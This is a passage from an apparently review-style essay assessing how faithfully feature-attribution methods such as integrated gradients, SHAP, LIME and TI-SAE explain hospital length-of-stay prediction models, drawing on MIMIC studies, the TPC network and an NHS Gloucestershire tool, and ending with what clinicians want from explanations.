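Gradient-based methods did worse on a temporal convolutional network, the same type of network as TPC's temporal part. The best of them gave an area of 0.581, compared with 0.605 for random removal and 0.446 for ArchDetect. This is a reason to doubt integrated gradients on TPC, but it isn't conclusive. In the same study, replacing single inputs with a baseline value gave an area of 0.425 on the Transformer, while occlusion, which replaces blocks of inputs in the same way, gave 0.653. Such a large gap between similar methods suggests that the settings affected the results considerably.

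Retraining also means that the test uses a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose again that a network forecasts $2 + 4v$ days and that creatinine always equals ventilation in the data. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to ventilation. But if a tester removes ventilation and retrains, the new network can use creatinine instead and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution fails the test. Hospital records contain a lot of this duplication. With random removal, Meng and colleagues' Transformer had an average accuracy score of 0.662, only slightly below its 0.686 with complete records.

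### Synthetic data and random weights

With synthetic data, the researcher decides which inputs determine the outcome and can then check whether a method ranks them highest. Ismail and colleagues placed the signal in a known block of cells and found that many methods identified the right variables little better than a random ranking. This test is limited because the researcher knows where the signal is in the data, but not which parts of it the network uses.

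In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler check. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change the attribution. They randomised either a growing number of layers or one layer at a time, and compared the attributions before and after. For the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new explanation. In a second check, they trained the network on shuffled outcomes, which for length of stay would mean giving each patient another patient's stay.

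*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed these checks on image networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both designed for images, among the methods that do not depend on the network's weights.

Gradient times input, one of the methods that researchers apply to patient records, needs particular care. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its attributions still showed the outline of a handwritten 3 when the network had trained on randomised data, because multiplying by the input gives blank pixels a score of zero whatever the network has learned. In a patient's record, the same multiplication could rank an extreme laboratory value highly, and a clinician would probably find that ranking plausible.

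Passing the check is only weak evidence of faithfulness. The plain gradient passes because it depends on the weights, but it still assigns zero to a high creatinine value once the predicted stay no longer rises with creatinine.

### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare six methods and a random ranking on MIMIC-IV. They trained three networks each to predict death, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) and length of stay from diagnosis codes and laboratory results. The networks were StageNet, which processes the record in order; a Transformer; and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. The length-of-stay data contained 220,853 samples, but the team explained predictions for only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task because SHAP and LIME are slow.

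Each method's combined score is its comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus its sufficiency. Each cell in the table shows how often the method in the row scored higher than the method in the column. Most comparisons cover nine combinations of task and network, but those with gradient-weighted attention, the method of Chefer and colleagues, cover only six because StageNet has no suitable attention layer.

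| | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| KernelSHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 |
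| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |
| Random | 0/6 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | – |

Only gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP always beat the random ranking. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a network with attention layers. The table shows how often each method won, but not by how much. This matters for the top two methods because integrated gradients was close behind whenever it did not come first.

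Gradient-weighted attention no longer ranked first on the Transformer that predicted length of stay. That network's accuracy was only 0.24, compared with about 0.58 for the other two, and Fan and colleagues suggest that its poor training explains the result. This may be right, but a method should also explain a bad network faithfully, and a hospital trying to find out why its network performs badly needs a method that can. The length-of-stay evidence for gradient-weighted attention therefore comes from only one reasonably accurate network, StageAttn.

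LIME may have done poorly partly because it used only 200 altered copies per patient, while runs with many inputs often use thousands. On short texts, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP both did better than removing one word at a time, so LIME isn't generally unreliable.

Fan and colleagues also estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. They report that integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies roughly 40 hours, and that gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which implies about 3 hours. They conclude that SHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible for such tasks and advise against both.

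That conclusion holds for explaining every patient in a large database, but it is much weaker for use on a ward. The estimate of 300 hours equals about 8 seconds per prediction, so a unit with 16 patients and hourly forecasts would need about 50 minutes of computing a day. The stronger argument against SHAP here is that integrated gradients was faster and scored higher in seven of nine comparisons.

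### Learned clinical concepts

Yeo and colleagues explain a prediction with patterns that recur across patients, rather than with a separate score for each measurement. Their method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), is a second network that learns to rebuild the prediction network's internal values from a dictionary of 1,280 patterns. Each pattern combines a few variables with up to four time periods. One combines urea, creatinine and urine output, and a language model labelled it as acute kidney injury with low urine output. A separate selector then picks the patterns that matter most for each prediction.

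The test of TI-SAE used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The three tasks were predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than 7 days. The five networks were a Transformer that sorts measurements into bins, a pretrained version of the same Transformer, and three published designs for health records, HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS. Each removed measurement was replaced with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable. The table shows the AOPC, averaged over the tasks and databases.

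| Network | TI-SAE | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned Transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Binned Transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE scored highest of all the methods on four networks but did badly on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS averages each layer's output with its input, which makes the internal numbers for different measurements increasingly alike. TI-SAE can connect a pattern to particular variables only if those numbers remain distinct. A developer would therefore have to test TI-SAE on each new network before using it.

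The averages hide weaker results for length of stay. These are the scores for predicting stays over 7 days:

| Network | MIMIC-III: TI-SAE | MIMIC-III: integrated gradients | MIMIC-IV: TI-SAE | MIMIC-IV: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned Transformer | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Binned Transformer, pretrained | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| HyMaTE | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
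| BAT | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| STraTS | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.056 |

Integrated gradients scored higher than TI-SAE in four of the ten cases, and several of the other differences were small. TI-SAE had a large lead in both databases only on HyMaTE.

The methods rank differently on sufficiency. For the binned Transformer on MIMIC-IV, keeping only the 10% of measurements ranked highest by each method changed the length-of-stay prediction by 0.054 with TI-SAE, 0.048 with integrated gradients and 0.010 with TimeSHAP, compared with 0.036 for a random 10%. TimeSHAP therefore preserved the prediction best, although its comprehensiveness was barely above random. Random selection may have beaten TI-SAE and integrated gradients because it draws from the whole record, while the top-ranked measurements can all come from one episode.

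Yeo and colleagues also tested plausibility, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. They counted a measurement as severe if its organ system scored above 0, and calculated how often a severe measurement had a higher attribution than a non-severe one. Random attributions would score 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, TI-SAE scored between 0.536 and 0.614 and integrated gradients between 0.545 and 0.596, so neither matched the severity scores closely.

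For stays over 7 days, TI-SAE's plausibility on the binned Transformer was 0.699 on MIMIC-III but 0.312 on MIMIC-IV. The second score is well below chance, so the attributions were generally higher for non-severe measurements than for severe ones. The attributions could still be faithful, because normal results are good evidence that a patient will leave soon. Results for WinIT also show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On STraTS, its average plausibility was the highest of any method, at 0.621, but its AOPC was less than half that of integrated gradients.

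Four experienced hospital clinicians rated 30 of the dictionary's labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, though they often disagreed about individual labels. Six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician, for example because a label specified a type of shock that the variables could not identify. The clinicians rated the dictionary for predicting death, so their ratings don't show that the patterns for long stays make sense. The ratings also measure only how well a label fits its pattern, not whether the network relied on that pattern.

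A language model wrote explanations based either on TI-SAE's labelled patterns or on a list of top-ranked measurements, and another language model judged 50 pairs of them. It preferred explanations based on TI-SAE to those based on integrated gradients by 33 to 15 for reasoning in terms of clinical concepts, and by 32 to 18 for practical usefulness. The clinicians' majority preferences also favoured TI-SAE. The two methods were nearly tied on faithfulness.

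When Yeo and colleagues removed labels such as "acute kidney injury", much of this advantage disappeared, and the patterns no longer clearly beat ordinary attributions. The preference was therefore largely for text with clinical names, so it is weak evidence of whether the patterns describe the network better.

Making the patterns easier to read may even make them less faithful. TI-SAE encourages each pattern to use variables from a single organ system. When the researchers switched this off for one network that predicts death, the AOPC rose from 0.149 to 0.184, but the share of patterns with at least two variables from the same organ system fell from 92% to 37%.

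### What the studies agree on

Fan et al. and Yeo et al. both tested integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and a random ranking on MIMIC-IV, on tasks that included predicting death and length of stay. In both studies, integrated gradients did better than SHAP in most comparisons and always beat the random ranking. For stays over 7 days, it had a higher AOPC than TimeSHAP in all ten cases. Meng et al. used a different test and also found that integrated gradients beat sampled Shapley values on all four networks where they tried both.

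This doesn't show that Shapley values are less faithful in principle, because all three studies estimated them from samples, and a record with thousands of inputs may need far more samples than the studies used. For a hospital, though, the faithfulness of the estimates it can feasibly compute matters most.

The two studies' results on attention are compatible because they tested different versions of it. Fan and colleagues found that attention weighted by its gradients was the best method. Yeo and colleagues tested attention weights without gradient weighting, and these scored below integrated gradients on three of the four networks where they were tested.

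Integrated gradients is therefore the safest choice among the widely tested methods, and gradient-weighted attention is a faster alternative for networks with attention layers. Fan and colleagues treated length of stay as a set of classes, and Yeo and colleagues treated it as a yes-or-no outcome, so neither study tested a network like TPC, which predicts a number of days.

### How the choice of test affects the winner

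All removal tests need a rule for what replaces the removed values. Yeo and colleagues repeated their test with two other rules: deleting each measurement, and replacing it with the variable's median in the training data.

| Network | Deleted: TI-SAE | Deleted: integrated gradients | Median: TI-SAE | Median: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned Transformer | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
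| Binned Transformer, pretrained | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.118 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| STraTS | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.106 |

TI-SAE beat integrated gradients on four networks in the nearest-value test, three in the deletion test and only one in the median test. One likely reason for the median result is that integrated gradients also used the median as its baseline. Its attributions therefore describe how the prediction changes as each measurement moves away from the median, which is close to what the median test measures. Other methods' scores varied even more between tests. Dynamask's score on STraTS was 0.252 with deletion, the highest of any method, but 0.034 with the nearest value.

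The ranking of methods can stay the same when the replacement rule changes. When *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* replaced each removed word with a neutral placeholder, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 on one task, but the methods that test combinations of words still ranked highest. The rule may matter less for text because a text has fewer near-duplicates than an hourly hospital record.

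Unrealistic records can also inflate the scores, since a forecast may change only because the altered record describes an impossible patient. Random rankings help to estimate this effect, since removing inputs at random also creates unrealistic records. For the binned Transformer, the random ranking scored 0.002 when removed inputs were replaced with the nearest value and 0.022 when they were replaced with the median. The increase may come partly from unrealistic records and partly from the median removing more information.

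TI-SAE has an advantage because its selector is trained on a goal that closely resembles the test. The selector is rewarded when the chosen patterns alone reproduce the network's output, as in sufficiency, and when leaving them out changes the output, as in comprehensiveness. When Yeo and colleagues chose the most active patterns instead of using the trained selector, the average scores on the five networks ranged from 0.006 to 0.037, all worse than those of integrated gradients.

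However, the training goal cannot explain the whole result. A selector trained the same way on the network's internal numbers, without the dictionary, scored 0.038 on a task where the full method scored 0.149. The dictionary evidently contributes something, but a fairer comparison would also include a test that the selector was not trained for.

The toy network shows how strongly a test can favour a method that matches it. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues describe, uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. Each trial alters some inputs in the record and compares the sum of their attributions with the actual change in the forecast. The score is the average squared difference, so lower is better. For the patient with both problems, removing ventilation changes the forecast by 8 days, removing creatinine changes it by 4 and removing both changes it by 8.

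| Method | Ventilation, creatinine (days) | Infidelity, one input removed at a time | Infidelity, with removal of both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 8, 4 | 0 | 5.33 |
| LIME | 6.92, 2.92 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| Shapley value | 6, 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.33, 2.67 | 4.44 | 2.96 |

Occlusion scores perfectly when the test removes one input at a time, because occlusion calculates its attributions the same way. Adding a single case with both inputs missing makes it the worst of the four methods. Tests that check whether the attributions add up to the change in the forecast have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with the completeness property pass such a test trivially.

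Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures. They don't think this means one of the measures must be wrong, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify which altered records to compare, what response counts in an explanation's favour or how to combine the results. They argue that these choices have to be justified by how people will use the explanation.

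To find out whether a length-of-stay network relies on diagnosis codes entered late, a developer should delete those codes. A clinician who asks why a forecast is longer than it would be with normal results needs a test that substitutes normal results. Very long stays are a small share of admissions, so a method could fail for all of them and still have a good average faithfulness score. A hospital that mainly wants to understand its long-stay forecasts should therefore calculate scores for those patients separately.

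## What have attributions of length-of-stay models shown, and does it match clinical knowledge?

Developers who publish attributions for a length-of-stay model often compare them with clinical knowledge instead of removing the top-ranked inputs and rerunning the model. A doctor finds a list plausible when ventilator pressures rank first and implausible when it includes an eye disorder, but that judgment doesn't show whether the attribution is faithful or the forecast is sound.

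### Organ failure in the TPC network

Rocheteau and colleagues ranked TPC's eICU variables by their absolute integrated gradients from the mean baseline, averaged over the first 24 hours and then over the patients. They interpret the highest-ranked variables mainly as signs of organ failure and infection:

| Variables among the top 25 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Troponin I | Heart attack |
| Ventilator pressures, tidal volume, oxygen supplied | Mechanical ventilation for respiratory failure |
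| PTT, ALT, AST, alkaline phosphatase | Liver disease |
| Blood urea nitrogen, bilirubin | Kidney failure |
| Lactate, basophils, eosinophils | Infection, possibly sepsis |

Multi-organ failure and sepsis are known causes of long ICU stays, so the list is plausible, but its variables can be interpreted in more than one way. Bilirubin is usually a marker of liver disease rather than kidney failure, and the table would be just as plausible if it were moved up one row. PTT measures how long blood takes to clot, and slow clotting can reflect a failing liver or a dose of the blood thinner heparin. Most ICU measurements relate to some organ, so 25 variables picked at random from TPC's 87 hourly ones would probably also suggest organ failure.

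The ranking omits the signs of the attributions, so it does not show whether high urea, which Rocheteau and colleagues associate with kidney failure, lengthened the forecasts. If urea added 2 days to half the forecasts and subtracted 2 from the rest, while another variable subtracted 2 days from every forecast, both would have an average absolute attribution of 2 days. Because TPC's target counts death as the end of a stay, a very high troponin could lengthen the forecast for a patient who will recover slowly and shorten it for one who is likely to die.

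Taking the absolute value of each hour's attribution can also give a high rank to a variable that had no overall effect. TPC's temporal part can detect a rise by subtracting an earlier value from the current one. Suppose a network adds 0.3 days for each unit by which a variable has risen in two hours, and a patient's value has been steady at 10 units above the baseline. The variable then adds nothing to the forecast. Integrated gradients attribute +3 days to the current value and −3 days to the earlier one, which cancel out, but their absolute values add up to 6 days. Summing each variable's attributions over the hours before taking the absolute value would avoid this.

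In the main text, Rocheteau and colleagues do not test whether changing the top 25 variables affects the forecasts more than changing others. The list shows which variables integrated gradients ranks highly when computed from one baseline, and its match with clinical knowledge adds little evidence that the network depends on them.

### An eye disorder in a model of spine surgery

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2025), in *SurgeryLSTM*, predicted how long 2,077 patients would stay after planned spine surgery at a Californian hospital. Their main model, an LSTM with an attention layer, processes records from before the operation. It accounted for 86% of the variance in length of stay, compared with 85% for XGBoost.

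Bone disorder ranked first and chronic kidney disease second in XGBoost's own importance ranking. Other leading predictors were skin abscess, obesity and vitreous disorder, a problem with the gel inside the eye. In the SHAP results, surgical procedures such as spinal fusion were more prominent, and vitreous disorder had only a modest role. SHAP also associated older age with shorter stays, the opposite of what many clinicians would expect.

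These rankings describe XGBoost, not the LSTM. Cho and colleagues present them as part of their case for an explainable neural network, but their methods section mentions SHAP only for XGBoost. For the LSTM, they show attention weights, which peak near the date of surgery. They compare this pattern to clinical reasoning, but a weight on a date doesn't show which diagnosis or blood test affected the forecast.

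Cho and colleagues interpret the eye disorder as a sign that general health affects recovery. This is possible, since diabetes can cause bleeding into the vitreous and also slows healing. The result could also come from how they divided the data. Patients could have several records, and the LSTM's training data included overlapping sequences from the same patient. Cho and colleagues split the data at random but do not state whether they kept each patient's records together. If they didn't, a rare diagnosis could let a model identify a patient whose length of stay was in its training data. That might also explain part of the gap between XGBoost and a random forest, another tree-based model, which accounted for only 60% of the variance.

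### Interactions in a graph network

In *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, Guo, Bardhan and colleagues designed a network that scores pairs of variables as well as individual ones, because individual scores cannot show that ventilation and creatinine have a larger effect together than separately. The network uses the first 48 hours of 22,243 ICU stays from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient will leave the unit within 7 days.

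The network represents each patient as a graph with 47 nodes, one for each type of input, such as age or heart rate. Each node $i$ collects information from every node $j$ with an attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$. The network then averages the nodes, giving node $i$ a weight $\beta_i$, and makes its prediction from the result. The importance of a variable is $\beta_i$, and the importance of an interaction is

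$$\alpha_{ji}\,\beta_i$$

The weights into each node add up to 1, as do the $\beta_i$, so all the interaction scores also add up to 1. Respiratory diagnoses received the most attention on average (11.5%), followed by heart rate (8.6%) and age (7.8%). The highest-scoring interaction was from nutritional and anti-inflammatory drugs to heart rate, at 3.0%.

This score measures how information moves through the network, which differs from interaction in the usual sense. Suppose a network adds 3 days for a respiratory diagnosis and 2 days for old age, each regardless of the other. The two do not interact, but if the information about age reaches the output through the respiratory node, the connection between age and that node still gets a nonzero score. The score also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a combination makes a long stay more or less likely.

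In one published example, the network correctly predicted a long stay for a 46-year-old man. Respiratory diagnoses received 71.81% of the attention. Age contributed 17.954 percentage points of this, exactly as much as nutritional and anti-inflammatory drugs. Each contribution is a quarter of the 71.81%. The attention layer has four heads, which calculate separate sets of weights, so probably one head gave all its weight to age and another to the drugs. If so, the equal scores reflect the number of heads as much as anything about the patient.

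Guo and colleagues consider the explanations correct by design because the network uses the attention weights to make its prediction. But, as in other attention networks, the weights leave out how later layers use the information. They also report several checks:

- They deleted the respiratory diagnoses from the records, and age became the most important variable. Deleting diagnoses of blood disorders, which had received little attention, barely changed the explanation. They compared the attention scores before and after each deletion, but not the predictions, so this does not test faithfulness.
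- They plotted each patient's scores on a two-dimensional map. Adding the interaction scores separated short stays from long ones better, raising a separation index from 0.097 to 0.171 in one example. The scores therefore carry information about the outcome, but the network may not use the interactions to predict it.
- They added the ten highest-scoring interactions to a logistic regression, and a measure of its fit rose from 0.218 to 0.228. This is statistically significant but small, and it concerns the regression rather than the graph network.

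Two other methods gave interactions a much smaller role. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for single variables and selected pairs, predicted as accurately as the graph network. For the 46-year-old man, its 15 most important terms were all single variables. A Shapley method that scores pairs, applied to a third, equally accurate model, gave its top interaction an average effect of only 0.02 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that these methods miss interactions. The same results would also be expected if interactions added little to this prediction.

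They also matched each of the ten top interactions to a medical publication. For the link between anti-inflammatory drugs and heart rate, they cited evidence that corticosteroids can slow the heart. For body temperature and respiratory diagnoses, they cited a study of breathing in rats. These publications mostly show that two variables are related, not that their combination affects length of stay. With so much medical research, a reader could probably find a similar paper for most pairs of clinical variables.

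Six ICU physicians in Texas then rated five statements based on the explanations, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They generally disagreed with the two statements about patients as a group, which averaged below 3. The statement about age and respiratory disease in the 46-year-old man averaged 3.33, slightly above neutral. Guo and colleagues had expected the other two statements, about his skin problems and mental disorders, to matter little to the physicians, but these received similar ratings.

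Guo and colleagues interpret the ratings as general agreement with the patient-level explanations, but six raters are too few to show that, and they did not clearly distinguish the network's main reason from its minor ones. Four of the six thought the model could help with staffing and resources, but that opinion is about the forecast's usefulness, not its explanation.

### What the Gloucestershire tool explained

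The prototype at Gloucestershire Hospitals gives staff a score and an estimated length of stay in the patient's electronic record. NHS England's *Long stayers risk stratification* (2022) describes both outputs but does not mention any explanation of an individual patient's score.

In NHS England's *Long Stayer Risk Stratification*, the team started with a generative adversarial network, where one network produces artificial data and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell it apart from real data. The discriminator proved the most useful part, so they combined it with rules from an earlier analysis of the data to estimate the length of each stay. A further model turned that estimate into the risk score.

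The team built a separate statistical risk model to explain which factors made long stays more likely. Its factors can describe patterns in Gloucestershire's admissions, but they are not attributions of the network, which may use the same inputs differently. Staff also could not use a list of factors for the whole hospital to learn why one patient scored 5.

Simple models came close to the network's accuracy. NHSX's *Long Stayer Risk Stratification Baseline Models* used about 170,000 emergency admissions to the same hospitals. The best baseline was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as XGBoost does. Its average error was 4.12 days, compared with 3.8 days for the network, although NHSX does not state whether both were tested on the same patients. CatBoost failed to identify long stayers, who were the focus of the project.

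NHSX also trained CatBoost on the same inputs to predict the risk category directly, and the most important features changed. The model that predicted days relied mainly on age, how the patient arrived, serious illness and previous hospital visits. In the model that predicted risk categories, the month and weekday of arrival ranked highest. This second model had a balanced accuracy of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for random guessing among the five categories. NHSX suggests that the model's reliance on month and weekday may explain its many errors.

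### Why familiar features prove little

Cho and colleagues point out that bone disorder, kidney disease and spinal fusion match earlier findings on what prolongs a stay. A model can agree with clinical knowledge and still predict poorly, though such agreement is often used as evidence that a model is sound. The Gloucestershire baseline, a CatBoost model, ranked age and serious illness highly, as a doctor would, but NHSX judged it too inaccurate to use.

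A list of familiar variables is weak evidence that a model is sound, because an unsound model can easily produce one. Developers choose inputs that they expect to matter. In the spine surgery study, two surgeons helped to select the 647 features, so almost any ranking of them would include something a surgeon recognised. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of sound models and 80% of unsound ones rank familiar variables at the top. If a developer starts out thinking that a model has a 50% chance of being sound, a familiar list should raise that to only 53%, whereas an unfamiliar list should lower it to 33%. An unfamiliar list is more informative than a familiar one as long as most unsound models also produce familiar lists.

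A faithful attribution can also look wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, from an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A system that learned readable rules from the data produced one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

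The pattern was real, so a faithful attribution would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. An unfaithful method might have shown asthma raising it, which would have reassured doctors. The hospital could then have used the model to decide whom to send home, and asthma patients would have lost the care that kept them alive. The original researchers had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it because they could not see whether it had learned the same pattern or others like it.

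### Four causes of a mismatch

An attribution may conflict with clinical knowledge because the attribution method produced an artefact, the model is faulty, the feature is a proxy for treatment or severity, or the finding is true. Each of these explanations needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the method | A steady variable ranks highly because its opposite effects lost their signs | Change the variable and rerun the model |
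| Fault in the model | The model recognises patients from rare diagnoses | Keep each patient's records together when splitting the data, then retrain |
| Proxy for treatment or severity | Asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients | Ask what staff do differently for these patients |
| True finding | Arrival on a certain weekday lengthens the stay | Look for the same effect in other hospitals, then study its cause |

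The eye disorder in the spine surgery model could belong in any row. XGBoost's importance ranking may overstate the disorder's effect, since SHAP gave it a smaller role. The model may have used the diagnosis to recognise patients, or as a proxy for severe diabetes. The link might also be real, because patients with poor sight may need longer to walk safely after an operation. Cho and colleagues do not report enough to decide between these explanations.

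The easiest check is to delete the diagnosis from a patient's record and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, the developer can rule out an artefact for that patient and retrain the model on a proper split of the data. If the effect persists, the developer can then compare patients with similarly severe diabetes, with and without the eye disorder. The developer should consider last whether the finding is true, because confirming it requires evidence from outside the model.

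The association between older age and shorter stays also needs careful interpretation. Surgeons may offer planned operations only to the healthiest older patients, or they may perform the most complex operations on younger ones. In either case, age would be a proxy for patient health or surgical complexity, and the attribution would not mean that ageing speeds recovery.

### Staffing, social care and discharge places

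Some causes of a long stay are operational rather than medical. A patient may be well enough to leave intensive care but have to wait for a ward bed, or be ready to leave hospital but need a carer or a place in a care home. Discharges can also slow at weekends if fewer senior staff are available to approve them. Rocheteau and colleagues acknowledge that length of stay depends heavily on such factors, and that a model may become outdated as hospital practice changes.

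Waiting to be discharged can also make patients ill. NHS England reports that 23% of Gloucestershire's long stayers became unwell after staff had declared them fit for discharge, compared with 1% of patients overall. Blood tests from that period would show the illness, and an attribution could correctly rank them highly, even though something else originally caused the delay.

Hospital records often describe these causes poorly. The Gloucestershire baselines include whether a patient came from a care home, but not whether a care home had a free place. TPC has some inputs that describe the hospital, but they are fixed, so they don't show how many nurses were on duty on a given day. Dates can partly make up for this missing information, so the high rank of month and weekday in the NHSX classifier might reflect winter pressure or weekend staffing. The ranking might also be noise, because that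 model performed poorly.

If the record leaves out a cause, the network can use a related variable in its place. Suppose patients over 80 wait an average of 5 days for a care home place, and the network adds 5 days to their forecasts. The faithful attribution to age is 5 days. A clinician might conclude that older patients recover slowly, when they are actually waiting for a care home place. If the local authority then cut the wait to 1 day by opening more places, the network would still add 5 days until somebody retrained it.

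Errors can also differ between groups that the inputs do not identify. NHSX left ethnicity out of its models, but CatBoost overestimated the stays of Caribbean patients by 2.7 days compared with the average error. The group was small, and NHSX did not test the difference for significance. No list of important features would show such a difference, so a developer could find it only by comparing errors between groups.

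### Why a high attribution is not a target for treatment

People who promote length-of-stay tools sometimes treat predictors as causes. Peter Brindle, of the government programme that helped develop the Gloucestershire tool, claimed in Digital Health that identifying the factors behind a person's risk lets staff reduce them early. *Using AI to help identify long stay patients and improve outcomes*, a government case study from 2023, suggests that a doctor who sees a high score might avoid using a catheter, choose another ward or refer the patient to a physiotherapist.

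These may be good ideas, but the model provides no evidence for them. It learned which patients had stayed a long time, not what would have happened if staff had treated them differently. For example, how a patient arrived is one of the strongest predictors in the NHSX baseline, but a hospital could not shorten stays by changing how patients travel, because arriving by ambulance is a sign of serious illness. Age and previous hospital visits are also useful predictors that nobody can change.

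The mistake is easier to make with a laboratory value because doctors can change it. Suppose an attribution method assigns 4 days of a network's forecast to raised creatinine. Dialysis lowers the creatinine, and the next forecast is 4 days shorter. The patient's kidneys are still failing, so the actual stay may be as long as before, even if both attributions are faithful.

A risk score can still help staff decide which patients to offer a treatment that other research supports. The government case study notes that more walking and daily physiotherapy are known to shorten stays. To test whether this holds for the patients the tool selects, the hospital could offer early physiotherapy to a random half of those who score 5 and compare how long the two groups stay.

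## What do explanations do to clinicians' judgement?

Suppose a discharge planner sees a network's forecast of a 14-day stay next to a chart of attributions. Researchers could ask whether the planner likes the chart, test whether they understand it, ask how much they trust the network, record whether they accept the forecast, or check whether their decisions improve. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

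| Outcome | What researchers measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings and preferences between displays | Whether the chart describes the network correctly |
| Understanding | Answers to factual questions about the chart | Whether readers would act differently |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the model | Whether the model deserves it |
| Acceptance | How far clinicians move towards the model's advice | Whether the advice was right |
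| Better decisions | Decisions compared with the right answer, or patients' outcomes | Whether the benefit would carry over to other wards and models |

Only better decisions show that an explanation helps clinicians. Accepting a model's forecast is also a decision, so a rise in acceptance is easily mistaken for an improvement. Suppose that clinicians' own estimates are right 60% of the time and a model's forecasts are right 70% of the time, independently of each other. If clinicians accept half of the forecasts and use their own estimates otherwise, they are right 65% of the time. An explanation that raises acceptance to 80%, for right and wrong forecasts alike, increases their accuracy to 68%. If the model is right only 50% of the time, the same rise in acceptance lowers their accuracy from 55% to 52%.

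An explanation would be more useful if it raised clinicians' acceptance of correct forecasts to 80% and left their acceptance of wrong ones at 50%. They would then be right 73% of the time with the better model and 61% with the worse one. To test this, researchers have to include some wrong forecasts in their studies.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined a tool that warned of a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians imagined one that gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

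The clinicians wanted to know which variables had produced the prediction, for individual patients and across patients, so they could compare these with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was, which trends over time had influenced it, and what steps they could take. They saw little use for examples of similar patients when time was short, and pointed out that patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. They did not expect a perfect model, but they wanted to know when it was likely to fail, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history.

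Feature attribution shows which variables mattered to a prediction, and some methods also show which hours mattered. It does not measure how certain the prediction is or show which steps to take.

The clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and wanted the variables to agree with medical evidence, which is a request for plausibility. If a network relied on an administrative code, a faithful attribution would disappoint them, although it would give them a good reason to distrust the forecast. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who already knew about machine learning tools. Nobody had yet used the tools discussed in the interviews on the ward, so the clinicians could only describe what they expected.

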